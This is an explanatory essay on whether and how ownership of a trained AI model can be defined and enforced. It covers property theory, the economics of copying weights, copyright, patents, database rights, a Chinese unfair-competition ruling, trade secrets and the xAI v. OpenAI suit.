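# Who should own a strong machine intelligence, and whether ownership of a learned system can be enforced

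## What owning a learned system means

Strong machine intelligence, or general AI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The closest systems today are learned systems, programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than rules a person wrote. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and Moonshot AI in China build them at great expense. Some developers keep the finished model private and charge customers to send it requests, while others post it online for anyone to download.

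People already say that a company "owns" its model, and they argue about whether a company, a state or nobody should own a much stronger one. To do either clearly, we need to know what there is to own. A learned system has several parts, which different people can hold. Unlike a car or a field, some of these parts can be copied, so a second person can have them without the first losing them.

### The parts of a learned system

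To build a learned system, developers first gather an immense number of examples, many of them from the open internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a program can learn from. They also write a fairly short program that fixes the structure of the model, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In pre-training, the program predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the real continuation, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this across the whole collection. Further training, often on examples that people have written or graded, turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks.

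The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes development as a series of overlapping stages that use different resources and sometimes involve different developers. Pre-training requires large amounts of data and compute (chips, electricity and machine time). Data curation and some later training require a lot of human labour.

A learned system has seven parts worth distinguishing. The published methods are the papers and reports that explain how to build such a model, and the training code is the software that trains it. The next three parts are the data, the weights and the compute. The outputs are the answers the model produces, and access to the running service is the ability to send it requests and receive answers.

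A developer can release some components of a learned system and keep others. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Developing and protecting AI systems* describes openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer makes public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is somewhere in the middle. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company published the weights in July 2026, along with a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure. In its launch announcement, the company described the model's architecture at length but did not identify the training data. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 therefore has the finished model but not everything needed to reproduce it. People who wrote the web pages in a training set may also still have rights in their texts, a cloud company may own the chips, and customers have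 the answers they asked for on their own computers.

### Ownership as a bundle of rights

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, the American legal scholar Hohfeld (1913) complained that lawyers and laymen alike switch between using "property" to mean an object and using it to mean the legal relations people have to one another concerning that object. He thought the second usage far more accurate. People can switch meanings just as easily with AI, where "Anthropic's model" can mean a file or a set of entitlements concerning a file.

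Hohfeld broke such entitlements down into basic kinds, and four of them do most of the work in property. In the case of weights they look like this:

- A *liberty* (Hohfeld's word was "privilege"): the developer may run the model, because it owes nobody a duty not to.
- A *claim*: other people have a duty to the developer, for instance not to copy the file without permission.
- A *power*: the developer can change other people's duties, for instance by licensing the model or selling it.
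- An *immunity*: other people cannot cancel the developer's entitlements on their own say-so.

Each of these corresponds to a position that someone else holds. A claim, for example, has no force unless another person bears the duty. On this analysis, ownership of weights consists of many relations between the developer and everyone else concerning the weights file.

In 1961 the Oxford lawyer A. M. Honoré listed eleven features of ordinary ownership, using an umbrella as his example of something people own in this full sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* gives the whole list. Five rights, partly overlapping with his, matter most for a learned system: to *use* it (run the model), to *exclude* others from it, to *manage* it (decide who may run it and on what terms), to take the *income*, and to *transfer* all this to someone else. Honoré's list also includes burdens.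 Creditors can take the thing if the owner cannot pay, and the owner may not use it to harm others. Most later theorists drop the rule against harm because non-owners have that duty too.

The rights that make up ownership can go to different people, which is why lawyers call ownership a bundle of rights. Moonshot AI has given away most of its rights in Kimi K3 under a licence that lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, but it has kept some. A business that hosts models for others needs a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. A strict bundle theorist would say that once we have listed who may do what, there is no further question about who really owns Kimi K3.

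The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised in 2026) reports that some theorists resist the bundle view. They see property as a real relation between a person and a thing, and think that describing it as a bundle of rights obscures its importance for a free society. Others keep the bundle but treat the right to exclude as the key to it, and still others emphasize the owner's power to set the agenda for the thing. The choice hardly matters for an umbrella, since whoever keeps others away from it also decides what happens to it, but it matters a good deal for a model's weights. If ownership is mainly the right to exclude, a developer whose model leaks has lost in practice nearly everything that made it an owner, whatever its legal rights. If ownership is mainly the power to set the agenda, the loss is only partial, because the developer still decides what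 its own copy does.

### Ownership, possession and control

Owning a learned system means being entitled to it. Possessing it means having a usable copy of its weights on a machine within one's reach. Controlling it means having the practical power to decide what it does and who uses it, whether or not one is its legal owner. The same person owns, possesses and controls most household goods, but these roles are routinely split among different people when the property is a learned system.

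A developer that rents its compute can hold rights in a model's weights and still depend on its suppliers to run the model. Your AI Reference (2026), relying on CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reported that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity, and that either party can end the deal on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives the same monthly price and describes two larger arrangements, with Google and Amazon. To run its Claude models on SpaceX's machines, Anthropic has to load a copy of the weights onto them. This doesn't give SpaceX any right to use or sell Claude, but SpaceX has the building and can withdraw its share of the capacity by giving notice. Anthropic would then keep its rights in the weights but be less able to use them until it found other chips. Having several suppliers reduces the effect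 of losing one, but a developer that rents can do little else to protect itself.

A customer who only has access to a system is in a much weaker position than its owner. Anthropic's terms for schools let it end a customer's access at its sole discretion if it believes there is misuse. The school can use the model, but it never possesses it and can't stop anyone else from using it. Its contract binds one company, whereas an owner's claims bind an indefinite number of strangers. The school does control what it asks the model and what it does with the answers.

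A thief who has copied a system's weights and found machines to run them on possesses that copy and controls it completely, without being entitled to do so. The same is true of a car thief, but the developer, unlike the car's owner, still has its own copy, as good as before, and can go on running it and charging for its use. A court can restore the car owner's position by ordering the car returned, but returning a file achieves nothing if the thief has kept a duplicate.

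### Which parts run out, and which parts others can be kept from

Economists sort goods on two scales that explain the oddity of the stolen file. A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. It is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A loaf of bread is rival and excludable. A published theorem is neither. The parts of a learned system fall all over the place:

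| Part | Who may hold it | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Anyone who reads them | No | Hardly, once they are in print |
| Training code | The developer, or the public after a release | No | Yes, while it stays private |
| Data | Authors of the originals; the developer for its cleaned collection | No | Open web pages hardly, a private collection yes |
| Weights | The developer, licensees, downloaders, thieves | No | Yes, until a copy gets out |
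| Compute | A chip owner, or a tenant for a term | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs | The customer, and anyone the customer shows | No | Only until the customer passes them on |
| Access to the service | Customers, on the provider's terms | Partly, since each request takes machine time | Yes, by closing the account |

A developer sells less when a competitor runs a copy of its weights, but that loss cannot show that the developer already had a right to exclude the competitor. One could argue that the loss makes weights rival, since the competitor's use leaves less for the developer. *Notes to Property and Ownership* (Waldron and Penner, 2026) answers that the general form of this argument begs the question, because the lost profit comes from charging for permission, and a maker can charge for permission only if it already has a right to exclude. That seems correct as far as it goes. The loss may still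 be real, and it may be a good reason to create such a right.

Rivalry also determines how far the law can treat control as a sign of ownership. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which favours an independent registry of title to AI systems, draws on recent British legislation about digital assets. One of the statutes, written in the terms of Scots law, contains a test of rivalrousness and a presumption that whoever controls an asset owns it, unless someone proves otherwise. The presumption is sensible for a digital coin, because only one person at a time can spend it. But when someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the thief and the developer each have full control of a copy, so the presumption would favour them both. A registry might record who has title to a model, but it would need a test other than control to settle who that is.

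### Copying a large model and running it

In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) the company gives the size of its model as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter that makes 2.8 terabytes. A fast business line carries 10 gigabits a second, or 1.25 gigabytes, so a full copy takes

2,800 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes per second = 2,240 seconds,

which is about 37 minutes. The real file is smaller, because Moonshot AI stores most of the weights in a format of roughly four bits each. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is 21 minutes on the same line.

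To run the model, a computer has to hold the weights in the fast memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025) lists 288 gigabytes of memory for the B300, a large recent accelerator. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes and so needs ten of these chips, or eleven at the 268 gigabytes that SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists as usable. The smaller released file would fit into a single machine with eight such chips, for which NVIDIA states a total memory of 2.1 terabytes.

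The accelerators need memory for each user's conversation as well as for the weights, and they must exchange results quickly, so Moonshot AI recommends groups of 64 or more. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks, or "experts", and uses 16 of them for each piece of text. According to Moonshot AI, only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters are active at any one step. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but does little to reduce the memory needed, because the next piece of text may use different experts and all of them have to be in memory.

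Copying a model is cheap but running it is expensive, which protects an owner well against a lone hobbyist but less well against companies. The protection weakens as more rivals are able to rent the necessary compute. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot AI's own price. Anyone who has the file also avoids having to train the model.

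### Three questions about keeping others out

"Can anyone own a strong machine intelligence?" runs three questions together, and they can have different answers.

One sense of owning a learned system is being able to keep others from getting a particular file, the system's weights. A developer protects that file with locks, passwords and whatever legal protection weights turn out to have. A single failure may be enough to lose exclusive control permanently, because the file takes minutes to copy and nobody can be sure of having recovered every duplicate.

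Even perfect security around a model's weights would not stop a rival from building an equivalent system. The rival can train its own model using published methods, or train one on the first model's answers, which engineers call distillation. The new weights would be different numbers but produce much the same abilities. In July 2026 Moonshot AI conceded that its Kimi K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Yet in Moonshot's own comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 per cent, Claude Fable 5 88.0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8 per cent.

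A developer that controls a learned system may not be able to keep others from its benefits. These include the income from selling access and whatever people do with the answers, such as repairing a program, developing a drug or gaining an advantage over a competitor. A developer might hold the only copy of the only such system and still see most of the gain go to others, because it charges little, because a government taxes the income, or because customers publish what they found. It might also give the weights away, as Moonshot AI did, and still earn money from the service it runs on them.

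## What copyright, patents and database rights protect in a trained model

To keep strangers from using a model's weights, a developer needs a right that binds people who never signed a contract with it. Three intellectual property rights might apply. Copyright arises automatically when an author creates a work. A government office grants a patent after an examination. The European Union's database right is also automatic, but it rewards investment rather than creativity. The legislators who wrote these laws had never seen a file of 2.8 trillion numbers set by training rather than by a person, and courts have had few chances to decide how the laws apply to one. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), whose American chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights as of mid-2026.

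### Who would be the author

American copyright covers original works of authorship once someone has fixed them in a lasting form. A file on a disk is fixed, so everything depends on whether weights are a work of authorship. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think that they probably are not. They have two arguments:

1. *Authorship.* Copyright protects only what a human being has formed. An automatic process sets the weights. So weights have no author in the law's sense.
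2. *Function.* Copyright never extends to a procedure, process, system or method of operation, whatever form it takes. Weights are the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output. So even weights with an author would fall outside copyright.

It is now hard to dispute that copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his own machine listed as the author, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him on 18 March 2025. The Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* describes the case as depending on the meaning of "author". The Supreme Court declined to hear it a year later (Mills 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). But Thaler had described the picture as the machine's autonomous work, so the case doesn't establish how much human involvement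 would have been enough.

To assess how automatic training is, Henderson and Lemley borrow from the US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on prompts. The Office gave the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect the poem to mention copyright and sound like Shakespeare, but the machine determines the rhymes and the words in each line, so the user resembles a client instructing a commissioned artist. Chambers reports that in 2025 the Office took the same view of even very detailed prompts. Henderson and Lemley compare the developer to the client. The developer picks the data and the training method, and can push a model towards a political outlook by collecting texts that express it, but doesn't decide whether a particular weight comes out as 0.1 or 1.2.

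A developer could reasonably answer that photographers don't place the grains of silver in a photograph either, yet the US Supreme Court has protected photographs since 1884 because the photographer chooses the pose, the costume and the light. Deciding which texts to train on, and in what mixture, also takes judgment. But while we can see a photographer's choices in the picture, a developer's choices show up in what the model can do, and nobody looks at the weights for their expression. The Copyright Office did register "A Single Piece of American Cheese", an image made entirely of AI-generated parts, but according to the Daily Journal, the applicant had demonstrated control over the placing of each piece, whereas no developer places weights one by one.

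The argument from function has a different problem. Ordinary software is also functional, yet American copyright forbids copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes and people rarely read. Copying a weights file verbatim seems much the same. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is compiled from source code that programmers write by hand, while weights have no human-written original. That difference is real, but it means that the argument from function, as they defend it, depends on the argument that weights have no human author.

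European copyright does not protect expression dictated by technical function, a rule lawyers call merger. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* applies this rule to weights, on the grounds that each weight is a simple instruction that can take no form except that number. Function does not strictly dictate the numbers, because training the same model twice from different random starts produces different numbers with much the same abilities. But those differences come from chance, and neither chance nor a machine is an author.

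The developer might instead claim copyright in its dataset. In the United States, a collection qualifies if its maker selected or arranged the contents with at least a little creativity. Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping everything one can from the internet qualifies, although individual filtering decisions might. Even then, the copyright would cover only the selection. To extend it to the model, the developer would have to show that the weights are substantially similar to the dataset, and it is hard to see what a court would compare. The short program that runs the model is a better candidate for copyright, but a rival hardly needs it because several interchangeable programs can run the same weights.

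Unlike American law, British law deems a computer-generated work to have an author, namely the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. For a model's weights, that would naturally be the developer. The weights would still have to count as an original work of a kind that British copyright recognises, and no British court appears to have decided whether they do.

If copyright did cover weights, it would forbid others to copy the file, distribute it or make adapted versions. In the United States the right would last 95 or 120 years for a work that employees made for a company. It would not stop a rival from training its own model, because independent creation does not infringe. Meta came fairly close to testing such a right in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta gave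 up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

### Weights as a compressed copy of the training data

Another reply on the developer's behalf starts from the proposal in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) that training compresses the data into the weights, and that a prompt works as a key for retrieving some of it. The paper's example is the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Given the first word, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B assigned "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and it assigned every later word more than 0.9. General knowledge of English would not produce those figures, so the weights must hold the sentence in some form.

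The paper also estimates how hard the squeeze is. Meta trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a list of about 128,000. Recording one token takes 17 bits, and each weight takes 16:

15 trillion tokens × 17 bits = 255 trillion bits of text

70 billion weights × 16 bits = 1.12 trillion bits of weights

The training text is about 230 times the size of the weights. (The paper prints both totals a million times too high, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) The weights have room for roughly a thirteenth of a bit per token, far less than any known method needs to store ordinary prose exactly, so they can't contain an exact copy of the whole training set, even in compressed form. A famous sentence or hit song that appears many times in the data may be stored almost intact, but most web pages only slightly affect the general patterns the model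 learns.

Suppose a court accepted the compression view anyway. Compressing someone's novel does not make the novel yours. Franceschelli and colleagues accordingly treat the weights as a copy or an adaptation of the works in the training set, and they leave open whether a developer's choice of data and algorithms is enough to make it an author of anything. A reply that was supposed to rescue the developer's copyright may thus give rights over the file to novelists, newspapers and songwriters. (Whether those people also have a moral claim to the model is a separate matter.)

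Developers would be unwise to press the point in any case, since they argue the opposite when authors sue them. In its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI called the reproduction of articles "highly anomalous". Henderson and Lemley consider a trick that doesn't rely on other people's works. A developer could write its own text, force the model to memorise it, and then sue anyone who copies the weights for copying the text. They find this technically dubious and doubt that anyone would try it. At best, the developer would own one passage in the file, just as a songwriter would own any lyrics stored there.

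Authors have been keener on the compression view, and courts have disagreed about it. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German music collecting society, against OpenAI, holding that the model contained song lyrics it had memorised. On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the American music generator Suno. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), Suno accepted that it had trained on the six compositions in the case, which included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and short, open-ended prompts produced recognisable versions of them. The court concluded that versions of the model on German servers contained the songs, and that storing them there was itself an infringement. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard detail.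 Neither Munich ruling is final.

London's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion within days of the first Munich ruling. It held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not contain or reproduce them, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. The disagreement is partly about evidence rather than law. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* notes that the London court was not shown near-identical outputs like those GEMA produced. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) explains.

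How easily a machine can extract a song from a model seems a better test of whether the model contains a copy than whether a person can read the song in the weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the Munich approach, objects that nobody can open a weights file and read a song in it, but that can't be the right test, since nobody can read a song in an MP3 file either. American courts may adopt a test based on ease of extraction, though none has yet settled the question. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that courts will find a copy of a work in a model only where extracting it is straightforward, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in such cases, although he had no clients as of July 2026.)

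The EU's highest court may not settle it soon either. In its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher is suing Google. The court's adviser, Szpunar (2026), accepts that training on protected works involves reproducing them. But he recommends that the judges decline to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges.

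The Munich orders expose a model's owner to more than damages. The court told Suno to stop storing the songs in its models and to stop offering in Germany a model trained on them. Nobody can simply find a song among billions of weights and delete it, so if the orders survive appeal, the holder of rights in a few minutes of music could keep a whole model off the German market. The company that trained the model, meanwhile, might have no copyright in it.

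### Patents on methods

A patent normally lasts for 20 years from filing, and anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention without permission during that time infringes it. With narrow exceptions, having invented the same thing independently is no defence. A patent on a method that every strong system needs would therefore block competitors from building an equivalent, which no copyright in weights could do.

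To get a patent, inventors must show that their invention is of an eligible kind, new and not obvious, and must describe it well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. Weights fail the first requirement because, as Chambers points out, bare numerical values do not fit any of the categories in the American statute. Methods of building and running models are more likely to qualify, but they must overcome the bar on patenting abstract ideas, which include mathematics. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice*, a court first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the claim is eligible only if it adds enough to turn the idea into a practical application.

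In *Recentive v. Fox*, the appeals court for patents held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not eligible for a patent unless the applicant has improved the machine learning itself. The patent office has since become more welcoming, and in its 2025 decision in *Desjardins* it told examiners to consider whether a claim improves how a computer functions and not to dismiss AI claims wholesale. New architectures and training procedures, the inventions a leading developer would most want to monopolise, have a fair chance of being eligible under that approach.

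European law reaches a similar result with a different test. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", and the European Patent Office looks for a technical effect. A neural network that detects irregular heartbeats in a monitoring device has one, but a network that only sorts documents by their content does not. A general-purpose model fits this test badly because its purpose varies with each user's request. An applicant would do better to claim a technical improvement in the computing, such as a design that needs less memory.

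To patent a training method, a developer must explain how it works, though it need not hand over the training data. Chambers contrasts two American applications. The patent office's appeal board rejected one that revealed neither the algorithm nor how the system produced its scores, and accepted another that identified the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and how to train it. A developer that patents its best training technique therefore reveals it to every competitor, including those in countries where it has no patent. It may also struggle to prove infringement, since rivals train their models in private data centres. Many developers patent selected improvements and keep the rest secret.

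Inventors, like authors, must be human. If an AI system proposes the experiments, picks the parameters and generates the candidate solutions, and no person conceives the invention, there may be no valid inventor and so no patent. A developer may therefore be able to patent fewer of its discoveries as it hands more of its research over to its models.

Google's patent on the transformer did not keep rivals out, though it was the patent most likely to give one company control of learned systems. Google researchers published the architecture in 2017, and nearly all large language models since then have used some version of it. Google obtained the patent in 2019. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all built their businesses or their research on transformers, although Google may have made demands of them in private.

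The transformer is only one case, but it shows that a patent on a central method need not produce a monopoly. There are several possible reasons. A patent covers only what its claims describe, so rivals can vary the design. A court might find the claims too abstract to be valid. Large competitors also hold patents and can countersue, although that threat would do little to deter a firm that owned a basic patent and sold no AI products.

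### The European database right

The EU's database right protects people who spend heavily on assembling information, even if they do so without creativity. A 1996 directive defines a database as a collection of independent works, data or other materials that are arranged systematically or methodically and individually accessible. For 15 years, a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents can forbid others to extract or re-use a substantial part of them, and a substantial new investment can start a fresh term. Wolters Kluwer argues that a model's weights could qualify, and Franceschelli and colleagues agree that the case is arguable.

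Individual access is the easiest requirement to meet, because each weight has an address, such as a row and column in a particular layer, and any program that can open the file can look it up.

The requirement that a database's items be independent is much harder to meet. The EU's Court of Justice treats items as independent if they can be separated without affecting their informative value. An entry in a football fixture list passes because a fan can learn from that line alone who plays whom on Saturday. Nobody can learn anything from a single weight without the other weights. Wolters Kluwer relies on a later case in which the court accepted that a topographical map can be a database, and measured the value of the extracted material by its worth to interested third parties. But a walker can use one footpath from a map, whereas people who want a model's weights want the whole file, or at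 least a large working part of it. A court that reads "database" broadly could still decide that the weights qualify, but the test seems to count against the developer.

The investment test also counts against it. The Court of Justice counts money spent on seeking out and collecting existing material, but not money spent on creating material. A developer's spending on compute looks like the second kind, because the weights did not exist until training produced them. The Wolters Kluwer article suggests that they did exist, both as abstract numbers and in the data. But dates and team names also exist before a football league draws up its fixtures, and the court still treated the league as creating the contents of its list. The article's better suggestion is to treat training as a way of structuring raw data, and so as an investment in presenting it, though "presenting" is an odd description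 when nobody can find the data in the resulting file.

No European court appears to have ruled on whether a model's weights are a database. If weights did qualify for the EU database right, the maker could act against people who copied the file and perhaps against those who distributed a version they had fine-tuned, or trained further. The maker could not act against a competitor whose own training produced different weights. Only makers based in the EU qualify, so a French developer such as Mistral might have the right, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI would not. The United States has no equivalent right.

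### A Chinese ruling on copied parameters

One court has decided a dispute over a model's parameters, and it protected the developer without relying on copyright, patents or database rights. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model on artists' hand-drawn characters and matching real-life data to turn users' selfies into animated characters. Yiruike then offered a similar effect in its B612 app. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the judges compared the two models and found their architecture and the data in some of their layers nearly identical. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

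On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a judgment for Douyin under a general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law rather than under copyright law. It reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a market advantage from it, and that Yiruike had breached the industry's recognised business ethics by directly using the model's architecture and parameters without permission. China Daily reports that the court later listed the case among ten notable rulings and said that it had filled a regulatory gap.

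This ruling comes closer to a right in weights than anything in American or European case law, but it is narrower than ownership because it protects a business only against a competitor's unfair conduct, not against everyone. It also depended on direct taking, which Douyin could show because two companies that train separately would not arrive at nearly the same weights. If a competitor had trained its own model to produce the same animated faces, its weights would have been different, and on this reasoning Douyin would have had no obvious complaint.

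## Trade secrets and contract terms

Trade secret law covers valuable information whether or not it has a human author or inventor, so the main doubt about copyright in weights doesn't arise. Contract law doesn't require an author either, and the developer of a closed model can refuse requests from anyone who hasn't accepted its terms. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because other intellectual property rights give them little protection.

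Trade secret law and contracts bind fewer people than ownership of a car or a field does. Trade secret law restrains people who got the information improperly or knew that someone else had, and a contract restrains the people who agreed to it.

### What counts as a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers business, scientific and technical information of any kind if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. An EU directive from the same year has nearly the same test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it so.

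To win a case, the holder must also prove misappropriation. Under the American statute, this means acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence. Disclosing or using the secret without consent also counts, if the person knew or should have known that it was improperly obtained. The EU directive uses the term "holder" rather than "owner", and according to its preamble it creates no exclusive right. In Hohfeld's terms, the holder has a claim only against people who wrongfully acquire, use or disclose the secret.

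The weights of a closed model fit the definition well because they would save a rival the cost of training, and customers get answers without seeing the file. Training methods also qualify while they stay private, including the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the record of what failed. A cleaned and filtered collection of a billion web pages can be a secret even though each page is public, since the EU directive protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of components that people may know individually.

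*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by a partner at the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, warns that confidential information about a leading model isn't automatically a trade secret, because much of it may be common knowledge in the field. A growing number of courts also want the plaintiff to identify the secret precisely. The article quotes the legal scholar John Villasenor, who says that a company can't just tell the court that "whatever it is doing, it is our trade secret". A file of weights easily meets this requirement because the company can point to it, but an engineer's sense of how to keep a long training run stable is much harder to pin down.

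### What rivals may still do

Trade secret law in the United States and Europe allows independent discovery. If two laboratories separately find the same training technique, each can keep it as a trade secret but, unlike a patent holder, neither can stop the other from using it. This is a serious gap in protection for a developer hoping to be the only one with a strong system, since its competitors are looking for the same techniques.

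Reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, is also lawful. Henderson and Lemley mention an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a closed model's answers to recover some of its weights exactly. Henderson and Lemley are less sure whether training a rival model on such answers counts as reverse engineering in the traditional sense. A developer can try to forbid both by contract. The EU directive allows for such clauses, because it permits reverse engineering only by people with no valid duty to refrain. American courts disagree about whether to enforce them.

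A trade secret ends when the information becomes generally known, even if a thief published it. Steptoe's *Trade secret litigation shows no signs of slowing* notes that companies can create trade secrets instantly and lose them "just as quickly". The thief still owes damages, but people who had no part in the theft may use the information. Copyright survives publication. When Moonshot AI posted Kimi K3's weights, it gave up any trade secret in them but kept whatever secrets it had in its training data.

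### Secrecy and the duty to disclose

Regulators increasingly want information that developers would prefer to keep secret. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, including how the model was trained, and give it to the authorities on request. The developer must also publish a summary of the content used for training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

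Publishing a trade secret destroys it. A developer can still disclose one to an official in confidence, although that adds to the number of people who could leak it. Legislators have therefore compromised. European officials owe a duty of confidentiality, and the public summary can describe sources in general terms. Californian developers may redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The problem is that developers make the initial decision about what outsiders can't check.

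A developer might argue that forced publication takes its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property for which the government must pay. But Monsanto had no claim to payment for data it submitted when the statute already allowed the government to disclose them. A government that announces its disclosure rules before a developer hands over its documents is therefore in a fairly strong position against such a claim.

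### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. According to Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, the company alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for its rival in quick succession that summer, and that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. Several had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over the encrypted app Signal.

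Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports that she thought xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but that allegations about what OpenAI itself had done were "notably absent".

xAI's second attempt centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li had worked on reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 model, an area in which xAI said OpenAI was lagging. xAI alleged that OpenAI knew a talk about his work would reveal its methods. His slides covered training recipes, which of them worked best and what had gone wrong, and the first page bore the words "confidential material".

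Lin dismissed this version of the complaint on 15 June 2026, without leave to amend. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* explains that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring, and that the complaint didn't show that OpenAI had asked for anything secret or that the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. xAI hadn't filed the slides or alleged that Li put them on the screen.

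The "confidential" label was not enough. To rely on it, the court would have had to assume that Li displayed the first page or read the label out. It would also have had to assume that the interviewers took the word to refer to xAI's information, not Li's own agreement to keep the recruitment quiet, and that they could tell a trade secret from merely sensitive material. Lin contrasted an earlier case in which a company received a report marked as Genentech's, confidential and internal only, with an instruction not to show it to others.

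She added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known. Under the federal statute, acquiring a secret requires active conduct, so someone who merely hears or receives it hasn't misappropriated it. Using it afterwards would be different, but xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI did so.

The court ruled only on whether xAI's allegations, if true, would make OpenAI liable. It did not decide whether any secrets changed hands. *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) notes that xAI is suing Li separately and that he denies wrongdoing. OpenAI says it never acquired xAI's secrets.

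Lin's worry about hiring seems right, since a looser rule would put employers at risk whenever they asked about a candidate's last job. But the ruling is awkward in that an interviewer who avoids finding out whether a technique is secret may be safer than one who asks.

### Proving that a secret went into a model

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used what Li or Fraiture took. Use of a stolen customer list is fairly easy to show, because the competitor starts calling the customers. Using a stolen training recipe leaves no trace that an outsider can see. The plaintiff needs the rival's internal records to prove use, but it can't demand them until it has plausibly alleged use.

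Beck Reed Riden finds a partial answer in *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a dispute over self-driving cars. WeRide's former chief executive had founded a competitor, which publicly demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did. Most other companies put it elsewhere, and WeRide's code was useful only with the radar in that position. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

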